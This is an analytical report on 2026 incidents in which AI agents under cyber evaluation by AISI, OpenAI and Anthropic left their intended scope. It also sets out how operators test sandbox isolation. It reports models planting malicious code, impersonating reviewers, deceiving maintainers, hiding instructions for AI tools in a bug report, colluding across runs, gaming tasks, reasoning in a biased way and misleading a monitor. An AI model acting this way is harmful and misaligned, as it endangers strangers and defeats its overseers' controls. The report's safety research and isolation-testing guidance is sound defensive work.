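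High-risk workloads may still use a cached web-content service where a specific workflow requires it. Other research workloads may use it to fetch live pages, but only case by case. The service sits between the sandboxes and the internet, as Artifactory did, and agents misused OpenAI's earlier web cache in May. OpenAI says the approved connections will be monitored for intrusions, data leaving the network and unusual traffic volumes. In its August report, it described much of this work as still under way.

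## Internet access granted on purpose without clear limits

In July 2026, agents in AISI's tests tried to deceive real people over an internet connection that the institute had deliberately switched on. The failure was that AISI had not clearly decided what the connection was for. The agents did not need a wrong network setting or an unknown software flaw to reach those people.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

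AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, with the developers' classifiers switched off. It used virtual machines to separate the agents from its other systems. According to OpenAI, each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The prompt listed the networks the agent could attack and several systems that were out of scope.

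Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread over nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

These rates do not reliably show how the models differ, because the runs influenced one another. AISI found that one agent had left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents used. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left in public. OpenAI's agents had shared files in a similar way through the company's package server, but AISI's agents used a public website, which the institute could not wipe between runs.

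In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched the web for words connected with the exercise and found an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the task. It submitted malicious code to the project and created a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. It also emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names and hid instructions for AI coding tools in a bug report. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline of the incident that covers 34.5 hours.

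A maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected that it was malicious and opened it in a sandbox, and the agent briefly gained access to that sandbox. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

In one action, GPT-5.6 Sol used a tunnelling service, which gives a machine on a private network a public address, to put a server in its own test environment on the internet, with attack code meant for software on the range. The attempt failed, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. Allowing all egress is still risky, because an agent may be able to use an outgoing connection to let outsiders in.

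### The decisions behind the incident

AISI stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox, while Willison was surprised that the agents had no network sandboxing. Both descriptions are accurate. The virtual machines protected AISI's own systems, and AISI found no attempt to break out of them, but there was no barrier to protect anyone else's systems.

These ranges had internet access by default, although AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The loosest network rules therefore applied to agents that were told to attack and had no classifiers to stop them. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved.

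AISI reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026). A model that can do this in a simulation may also be able to do it to a real company, so the result was directly relevant to whether such models should have internet access.

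AISI also gave the agents no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents were meant to attack only the simulated networks and not interact with systems outside them. Taken literally, this rule contradicts the reason for the connection, since an agent cannot download a tool without interacting with an outside system. AISI must have considered some outside interactions acceptable, but it did not tell the agents which.

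Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that AISI's technical report lists the missing instructions among five possible contributing factors. AISI said it had not been clear that models trained to behave as intended needed such instructions.

A workable rule might have allowed web searches and downloads but forbidden agents to open accounts, send messages or upload files. Agents could have ignored it, and *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. But engineers could have built network controls from a written rule, and staff who saw an agent break it, for example by opening a GitHub account, would not have had to work out for themselves whether this was allowed.

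Besides the three policy decisions, AISI made an ordinary configuration error. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which cites the technical report, agents on the harder range sometimes received instructions written for the other range. The comment also quotes a line from the prompt that told agents not to give up if their first approach failed. An agent that followed both parts of the prompt had a reason to look for its target on the internet.

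AISI's public summary says only that the fault affected "a number of runs", so outsiders cannot compare how often agents went out of bounds under the faulty prompt and under the correct one. AISI says the fault does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents also went out of bounds when they had the instructions they needed.

### A head start in the December test

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the beginning.

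Unlike the faulty prompt in July, which made a solvable task look impossible, this error made a hard task easier. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and a setup error completes the first one. If a model then succeeds in 12 runs out of 12, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, it can reliably complete the other nine steps. But if it would manage the first step only half the time, the intended test would produce about six successes, and if it could never manage that step, the test would produce none. The error may also have reduced the time and cost of the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

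The result is therefore best read as a measure of what the model could do for an attacker who already has some access, as many real attackers do, for example because they bought a stolen password. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. The setup error does little to weaken that advice.

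If GPT-5.6 Sol also had the extra access and still failed, the gap between the models is convincing. If it started with less access, the error may account for part of the gap.

The error also weakens what AISI can claim about the network. The abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a network whose security design had passed a review, but a design review cannot cover access that somebody later adds by mistake.

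After the July incident, AISI promised more checks that tasks were correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. Checking that a task is solvable would not catch an error that makes the task easier. To find unintended access, a tester would have to list everything the agent can reach at the start and compare the list with the design. If the tester included outside systems, the list could also reveal a mistaken internet connection.

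### Realism against isolation

AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. It says such access was common practice in tests of the most capable models.

Developers have serious reasons to allow internet access. Human attackers read manuals, look up published vulnerabilities and download other people's tools. A model without access might fail a test because it lacked a program that anyone could download in a minute. Its developer could then underestimate the model and choose safeguards that are too weak. Preloading tools only partly solves the problem, because the test's designers may leave out something useful. If they include only what the task requires, the selection hints at the solution.

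A closed range can nevertheless reproduce much of what an attacker gets from the internet:

| What an attacker uses the internet for | What a closed range can provide | What the test may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading tools | A local server with a large, general collection | Tools that nobody thought to include |
| Reading manuals and reports of known flaws | Saved copies | Recent material and unrestricted searching |
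| Controlling hacked machines and receiving stolen data | An extra machine inside the range | The difficulty of doing this over real networks |
| Deceiving people | Simulated people and websites | Realism, if the model notices the simulation |

AISI could have provided most of the necessary tools through a local server, so the need for tools did not alone justify access to the whole internet. Simulating people is harder. AISI's researchers did so when they replayed the July attack without internet access, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) leaves GPT-6 Astra out of those results because it recognised the simulation too often. A live connection avoids this problem only by exposing strangers to the attack, and a more realistic score is a poor reason to put people at risk when they have not agreed to take part.

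Open internet access can also make a score less accurate. An agent may find published answers, as Kimi K3 did on GitHub, or reuse what an agent in an earlier run left online. Mythos 5 spent hours on an unrelated software project, which gave AISI little evidence of how well the model could break into the range.

A closed range with a good supply of tools therefore seems the better choice in most cases for measuring skill at intrusion. Its scores may be somewhat too low, but testers can investigate this by searching the transcripts for tools that agents wanted and could not get, then add those tools and repeat the test. With an open connection, testers may discover their mistake only after an agent has attacked somebody.

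### Access that must be justified

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. These changes allowed it to resume most of its evaluation work. OpenAI has promised to review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access or reduced safeguards.

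Under the new rule, a range will have no internet access unless somebody requests it, whereas previously it would have had access unless somebody objected. But reviewers could undo this benefit by accepting weak justifications. AISI's reason in July was "The agents need to download tools," and a busy reviewer might well accept it again. A more useful request would name the tools, explain why local copies are not enough, and specify which sites the agents may contact and what they may do there.

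Approval should also lapse when a more capable model arrives. AISI had weighed the risk for earlier models but mistakenly kept relying on that judgement for newer ones. The Australian guidance recommends threat modelling, or working out how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access. If testers repeated this for each new model, they could regularly withdraw access that no longer seemed safe.

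AISI has also adopted a principle stricter than its rule. On October 23, AISI (2026) wrote that evaluation environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not the models behave as expected. An unrestricted internet connection cannot meet this standard, however good the reason for it, because an agent can use the connection to attack strangers. If agents need something from outside, the testers still have to provide it safely, for example by having a staff member download a tool, check it and copy it into the closed range.

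## How far the models' own behaviour explains the damage

The open connection in Irregular's environment let agents reach strangers' systems, but it did not make them attack. One view is that the damage came from an operational failure, in which people put an agent with instructions to attack into a badly configured environment and it followed those instructions. Another view is that it also came from a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not reliably act as their developers intended, because a well-aligned model would have noticed that it had left the exercise and stopped.

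In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence for this belief was the models' written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, revised this account after further experiments. It identifies two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task. The company also says that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements about them.

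The July account had placed most of the blame on a supplier's settings, so the revision goes against Anthropic's interest, which makes it more credible. The same report's finding that Anthropic's newer models behave better suits the company, so it needs more scrutiny.

### Mythos 5 and the signs of a real internet

Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package on PyPI, wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. To test whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed the result of each of its actions, one at a time, to instances of the same model that had not seen the rest of the run. These instances judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in three cases, or 1% of its actions. It had treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for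 the other 27%.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The fresh instances saw the results without the earlier context, which included the statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would have been slower to accept a web page as real, so part of the gap may come from reasonable trust in a false prompt.

Another experiment separates the two explanations better. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had settled on publishing the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. The figure had fallen to about 15% by about the 250th action and was near zero when the package went online. The false statement cannot explain the fall, because the prompt had not changed and evidence that the internet was real had kept accumulating. The model's growing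 commitment to its plan is a more likely cause. However, the answers are an imperfect measure of belief, because they also shifted abruptly when software summarised the model's record of its work.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. The model normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of cases, but did so in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note. When researchers asked why it was continuing despite a risk it had just admitted, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

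The most direct test of the July account used resampling, in which researchers rerun a model from a chosen point in a transcript after changing what it has seen. The researchers added signs that the network was real, such as the details of a genuine security certificate, just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If a sincere belief that it was in a simulation had caused the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

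Only a blunt statement stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. When the researchers inserted a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never used that route, though in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. The model explicitly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning for 234 actions. In 44 of these, one tool detected a signal in the internal activity that the environment was real. The tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence, so the evidence for biased reasoning comes mainly from the other experiments.

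### Different mistakes by other Claude models

The internal research model, which searched neighbouring network addresses after its target shut down, did investigate whether the internet was real. After spending roughly 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on this, it concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It classed 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a fresh instance classed 66% that way. By this measure, its bias was milder than that of Mythos 5, and when questioned later, it always admitted at least some of the bias.

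This model eventually recognised a real company and stopped, but that outcome was partly luck. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. Recognising a real company did help, since the model never stopped when a fictional company's name replaced the real one. Still, the original outcome was weaker evidence than it seemed in July that the model would avoid real targets once it knew about them.

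Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but wrongly assumed that it was authorised to access the system. It made this assumption because the site shared the fictional target's name and was reachable from the exercise. It identified the company as real in 89% of its answers to a direct question, and described its access as authorised in 75% of its answers to another. When researchers asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, the model acknowledged every time that it did not.

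The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated either, though it usually treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. A mistaken belief that the internet was simulated can therefore explain the conduct of at most two of the four models. All four continued towards the flag without establishing that they were allowed to touch the systems in their way.

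### AISI's replays of the July attack

At AISI, Mythos 5 attacked the maintainers of a real open-source project over a connection the testers had opened on purpose. In August the institute still did not know how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On October 23, AISI published an investigation alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The two teams had discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent inquiries would be.

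When an agent's record of a run becomes too long to process, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another AI model simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

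With about four pieces of evidence added, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it attacked in every replay. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check this.

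Mythos 5 was one of six models in this experiment, out of seven from Anthropic and OpenAI, that frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. The finding depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence in just three models that what the model said didn't match what it did.

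The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding tool, but a human programmer who uses the tool would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random errors would have pointed in both directions, so this pattern supports the charge of biased reasoning, although the researchers decided which arguments to count.

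METR had published no findings on either set of Claude incidents by early December, though its agreement with Anthropic initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. Until METR publishes, the evidence about Claude comes from the model's developer and from an institute whose own test went wrong.

### Tasks that agents could not solve

An agent can complete a solvable task without breaking any rules, but if the task has no solution, it can only give up or try something its designers did not intend. Its training has mostly rewarded it for finishing tasks.

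OpenAI found that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, or 22%, but that they made up 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. Some of the 198 may be extremely hard rather than impossible. Hard tasks also keep agents working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board.

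OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But the impossible tasks were neither rare nor unexpected. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and two of the agents in Irregular's environment lost their targets partway through. According to Cyber Daily, AISI also said its own configuration error had pushed agents towards more transgressive methods.

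Wijk and colleagues found that the agents at OpenAI recognised their attack as out of scope and unethical but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents. The agents did not need a mistaken belief about simulations to justify it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

The attack was also unnecessary for the agents' purpose. Wijk and colleagues report that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that let them work out the flag for any task. They held back because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not built such a check, so the flags would probably have earned a passing score. OpenAI presents the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the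 scoring worked. The second account fits better, because the agents already had the flags.

Similar behaviour had appeared in training. One agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used this to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that led the attack. The company had not meant to set impossible tasks, but rewarding the model for getting round them taught it to look for workarounds.

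Anthropic found something similar but weaker. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website was simulated, which was true in those cases. These episodes were concentrated in tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. The behaviour became less common as training went on, so Anthropic does not regard it as a proven cause.

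The company is more confident that it made a mistake by leaving some training tasks it had prepared out of the final Mythos 5. These tasks were impossible by design and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The company omitted them partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. In simulated tests, a version of the model trained on a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

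Both explanations therefore apply partly to unsolvable tasks. A broken target is an operational fault, but an agent's response to it depends on its training, which is also the developer's work.

### Why prompts should instruct instead of describe

In Irregular's tests, Claude was wrongly told that it had no internet access. Anthropic wrote in August that this may have led the model to question whether the systems it saw were real.

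Suppose the statement leads an agent to put the chance that it is on the real internet at 1%. It then finds a certificate that is ten times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds rise from 1:99 to 10:99, a chance of about 9%. The same certificate would take an agent that started at 50% to about 91%. The misled agent needs three independent clues of this strength in total to reach the same confidence, and in practice it may need more, because a good simulation would fake several clues at once.

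A false statement can delay a careful agent in stopping. It is a weaker excuse for an agent that has taken hundreds of actions on the real internet, because by then the clues that the internet was real should have outweighed the statement.

Another weakness of the statement "You do not have internet access" is that it describes the network but does not forbid using it. An agent that finds a connection anyway can conclude that the description was wrong and carry on, or that whatever it has reached must be part of the exercise. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if an engineer has left the connection open, so an agent that reaches a real web page has a reason to stop.

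Anthropic therefore asks organisations that test its less restricted models to phrase boundaries as instructions. It also asks them to state the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt. The experiments on Claude support this advice, because the models responded much more to prohibitions than to evidence of what was real.

| Model and setting | After more evidence that the target was real | After a statement that it was off limits |
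|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in Irregular's exercise | Went ahead in about 45% of reruns, as before | Stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the scope came immediately before |
| Opus 4.7 in Irregular's exercise | Contacted the company's site in 67% of reruns, against 69% before | Contacted it in 23% after a warning on the site, and in none after a firm note from the operator |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's replay | Attacked in every replay | Attacked in 3 of 25 replays |

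Instructions also become less effective as the model takes more turns. The reminder that stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns stopped it in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. A rule at the top of a prompt may be thousands of turns old by the time it matters. But Anthropic inserted its reminder when an attack was already under way, and a rule read at the start might keep the model from starting one. The experiments did not compare the two wordings from the beginning of a run, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

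In preliminary tests using complete runs, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its previous level when they ran with the prompt and harness of Codex, its coding product. The Codex prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds, but OpenAI changed the harness at the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed to the prompt alone. The result does suggest that the bare prompts used for testing research models contributed to the behaviour.

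### Replications that are themselves simulations

The incidents involved few transcripts, so Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and ran it 150 times. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Claude Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%.

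The newer models did clearly better than Mythos 5, but not better than all their predecessors. Opus 4.7 scored 22% although it had attacked a real company four times, so a low score in this test does not guarantee good conduct elsewhere.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The AISI and Anthropic studies both rank Mythos 5 as the worst, but they differ greatly on the newer Claude models, partly because AISI's figures cover only the last stage of an attack, while Anthropic also counted earlier ones. Anthropic's simulation also adapts during the run to draw out bad behaviour. The percentages can be used to compare models within one study, but not to predict how often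 a model would attack somebody in an ordinary test.

The models may notice that they are in a simulation. In Anthropic's replication, whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had first correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The experiment cannot show whether the same model would have stopped if the people had been real, so its results could make the models look more dangerous than they are.

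A model that realises somebody is testing its alignment may behave well for that reason alone, which could make it look safer than it is. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of AISI's runs, whereas the newer Claude models did so much more often. AISI therefore cannot say whether the newer models attacked less because their alignment had improved or because they had recognised the test. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's evidence of progress.

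Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. This is sensible, because in July Mythos 5 said that real maintainers were not real. An agent that attacks whenever it believes the target is fake is safe only if it can reliably tell real targets from fake ones, and the incidents showed that it cannot.

### What a closed boundary or a better model would have changed

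The operational explanation fits what happened in Irregular's environment. Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause, and closing the open connection would have stopped Mythos 5 regardless of what it believed about simulations, and Opus 4.7 regardless of what it assumed about permission.

The explanation fits OpenAI's case less well, because agents there got out by exploiting unknown flaws. Their persistent attempts to cheat helped break the boundary, so their behaviour explains more of the damage than it does at Irregular. Such agents might also have looked for flaws in a properly sealed version of Irregular's environment, though nothing in Anthropic's four incidents shows that they would have succeeded.

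There is also good evidence that a better-behaved model would have limited the harm, though it might not have prevented all of it. Most of the models in AISI's July tests left outsiders alone despite the open connection, but the tests had relatively few runs. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 transcript from the point where the model chose to publish its package to PyPI. Opus 5 declined to continue every time, and Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85% of reruns. But when Opus 5 took over from the internal research model just as that model was about to attack neighbouring machines belonging to strangers, it almost always went ahead.

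Better behaviour lowers the rate of attacks, but testers run agents so many times that even a low rate can produce many attacks. If a model attacked outsiders in 0.3% of runs, the lowest rate above zero in AISI's study, 10,000 runs with an open connection would produce about 30 attacks. In a test of attack skills, the sandbox boundary therefore has to provide most of the protection.

Outside such tests, the model's behaviour matters more, because many users give agents an ordinary internet connection. Anthropic thinks the misconduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to attack anything, but its own experiments give some reason for doubt. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that the model could not complete without probing or crossing a sandbox boundary, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. The newer models tried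 much less often, Opus 5 in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Biased reasoning can also weaken other safeguards. When Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to an AI monitor that reviews runs after they end, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. It flagged about half when given the transcript without the reasoning.

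## How isolation is tested before a run

In tests of attack skill, several models have continued their attacks through open connections into third parties' systems, so operators need to find those connections before the agents do. Isolation is validated when someone has tested it from inside the running sandbox and recorded the results. Published procedures differ, but together they suggest a sequence. The operator lists the connections that must not work, reviews the settings, calculates which paths the network allows, tries the forbidden connections from inside the sandbox, and has a capable model attack the sandbox under supervision. After a change, the operator repeats any steps whose results it could have affected.

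### Writing the claim as forbidden connections

The claim "no internet access" is hard to test because it does not specify which connections a tester should try. When AWS (2021) announced a tool for checking networks, it gave examples of rules precise enough for a computer to check, such as "Databases should never be accessible from the Internet". A similar rule for a sandbox might be "No machine in the exercise may exchange data with any system outside it, except that the agent's container may request packages from the internal mirror." This rule applies default deny to the claim itself by forbidding every connection that is not a stated exception.

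Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, point out that "A should reach B", where A and B are groups of machines, can mean four things, depending on whether the writer means all or only some of the machines in each group. An isolation rule needs the strictest reading, in which no machine in the exercise can reach any outside system. Finding that one container cannot load one website confirms very little of that.

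Writing the rule down catches disagreements early. If a developer expects a closed network but its evaluation partner expects agents to download tools, the list of exceptions will reveal the conflict. AISI designed its sandboxing protocol partly to prompt such discussions between technical staff and the senior people responsible for an evaluation, and recommends tailoring each sandbox to the evaluation's design. But a written rule does not show what engineers have built, and guidelines protect an evaluation only if staff apply them. AISI had published its protocol well before July 2026, when its cyber ranges still had open internet access by default.

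### Reviewing the settings

The operator next compares the settings with the rule. METR runs evaluations on a platform called Hawk. METR's documentation for it, *Sandbox Network Isolation*, tells users to generate the final network rules before a sensitive run and confirm that the rules list only the intended destinations.

The final network rules can be much broader than the setting that produced them. In Hawk's standard mode, if a task's author gives one container internet access, every other container in that sandbox gets it too, unless its own settings cut it off from the network. A reviewer who read only the settings of the agent's container could easily miss this. When Hawk sends traffic through its proxy, the usual list of permitted domains is empty and the real one is in the proxy's policy, so a reviewer who checked only the usual list could also conclude that the sandbox had no access.

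Some traffic bypasses the firewall rules that a reviewer checks. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a machine's ordinary firewall settings, called security groups, do not filter DNS lookups through Amazon's resolver or requests to the metadata service, which gives the machine information about itself and can issue it credentials. AWS documents both exceptions, but a reviewer who sees an empty list of outbound rules has little reason to look them up.

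A review also assumes that the software applies the settings. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a product that prints a warning and runs the agent's job without isolation if the sandboxing software is unavailable or lacks the privileges it needs. The settings file would look correct whether or not the job was isolated. Operators can prevent this by making the sandbox compulsory. Hawk's strict mode, described in METR's *Isolation Levels*, does not start a run if it cannot apply one of its controls. This is much safer for tests that run thousands of times, because staff will notice a run that does not start but may never read a warning.

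### Calculating the possible paths

A person can trace a few connections by eye, but checking a large network requires software. Batfish, built by Brown and colleagues, reads the configuration files of a network's routers and firewalls, works out where each device would send traffic, and checks rules such as "no packet from A reaches B". Engineers can run it before they apply a change, and it can analyse a network of thousands of devices in minutes. It considers every possible packet, including traffic on unusual ports that a human tester would probably never try.

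The result is only as accurate as Batfish's model of the devices. Brown and colleagues found that most errors in the model came from undocumented behaviour, such as what a router does when a setting refers to a rule that nobody has defined. They began testing unusual configurations in an emulator, which greatly reduced the errors but does not guarantee that the model matches reality. They also warn that a complete analysis reports many violations that are technically real but unimportant, and that a serious one can be overlooked among them.

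Amazon offers two tools of this kind for its own cloud. Reachability Analyzer takes one source and one destination, then shows either a path between them or the component that blocks it. Network Access Analyzer searches for any path that breaks a rule the customer has written. Neither sends any traffic, and both have gaps that matter for sandboxes:

- Both analyse only IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems. A clean result leaves the newer system, IPv6, unexamined.
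- Reachability Analyzer does not support firewall rules based on lists of domains, according to AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works*. Many allowlists take that form.
- Network Access Analyzer ignores the rules of network firewalls, so it may report a path that a firewall actually blocks, as AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026) explains. This error wastes time but does not hide an open connection.

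A more basic limitation is that these tools follow packets, so they can miss indirect paths. When a package server receives a request from the sandbox, it ends that connection and opens a new one to fetch the package. An analysis that starts at the sandbox may therefore stop at the server and find no route to the internet, so engineers have to run a separate analysis that starts at the server.

### Probing from inside the sandbox

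A probe is a command that tries a forbidden connection from inside the running sandbox. It can expose settings that the software failed to apply, but it misses any route the tester does not try. In an attack exercise, the missed routes include those the agent could open by capturing machines or credentials.

Probes can fail for reasons unrelated to the boundary. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* includes a short script that tries to load a public web page within five seconds. If the attempt fails, the script reports that the sandbox blocked it, as expected. It would report the same result if the sandbox lacked the program that loads the page, if the page took six seconds to arrive, or if the outside server returned an error. In the last two cases, the sandbox could have no network restrictions at all. Aident warns readers not to treat a single failed request as proof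 and advises testing both a domain name and an IP address.

Testers usually include a positive control, a connection that should work, and try it with the same command. If the control fails, the tester must repair the probe before drawing any conclusion. According to METR's documentation, for example, some versions of wget, a common program for downloading files, cannot fetch encrypted pages through Hawk's proxy. A tester who used one of these versions would see failures even for sites that the sandbox is allowed to reach.

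A test can also report a leak that doesn't exist. In one of Hawk's configurations, the proxy accepts a connection before it has contacted the destination, so a scan shows every port as open. A tester can avoid both false alarms and missed leaks by setting up a server outside the sandbox and checking what arrives there. The tester can also use the server's log to find one-way leaks, in which data gets out but the sandbox receives no reply.

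### A worked test of a "no internet" claim

Suppose an agent will work in a container on a rented cloud machine. It is allowed to attack one target and install approved packages from an internal server. The harness runs outside the sandbox and sends the agent's requests to the model. The operators claim that neither the container nor the model can exchange data with the internet during the run. To check this, a tester sets up a web server on the internet with IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and registers a domain whose DNS lookups go to a machine the tester controls.

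| Connection | What the tester tries | Expected result | Observed result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control, inside | Load a page from the target, using the same command as in the web tests | Page loads | Page loads | The command works |
| Positive control, outside | Load the outside server's page from an ordinary computer, over IPv4 and IPv6 | Page loads | Page loads over both | The server is running |
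| Web traffic | Load that page from the container, by name and by IPv4 address | No connection | Both attempts time out and the server logs nothing | Closed |
| IPv6 | Load that page by its IPv6 address | No connection | Page loads | **Open** |
| Name lookup | Look up a random name under the tester's domain | No query arrives | The container gets an error, but the query arrives | **Open** |
| Cloud metadata address | Request information at the service's IPv4 and IPv6 addresses | No answer | No answer from either | Closed |
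| Package server | Install an approved package, then ask the server to fetch the outside page | Package installs and the server refuses the page | As expected | Closed to the requests tried |
| Model interface | Have the model call its provider's web search tool | Refusal | Search results | **Open** |

A tester who tried only ordinary web traffic would have concluded that this sandbox was isolated. In the case shown in the IPv6 row, the engineers had written firewall rules only for IPv4 addresses. This error is easy to make because many firewalls need separate rules for IPv4 and IPv6, and a page requested by name may load over either.

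The resolver passed the query to the tester's machine even though the name lookup returned an error inside the container, so the error alone did not show that the query was blocked. The test needs a random name because a resolver caches recent answers and may not forward a repeated query. AWS's *Secure your Amazon VPC DNS resolution* confirms that Amazon's ordinary network filters do not cover these queries, so blocking them there requires a separate DNS firewall or another resolver.

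The metadata service can have both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address, as AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* notes, so the tester tries both. An error message from the service counts as an answer because it proves that the request arrived. The tester should first confirm that the service answers the host, because if it were switched off, getting no answer from inside the sandbox would reveal nothing about the boundary.

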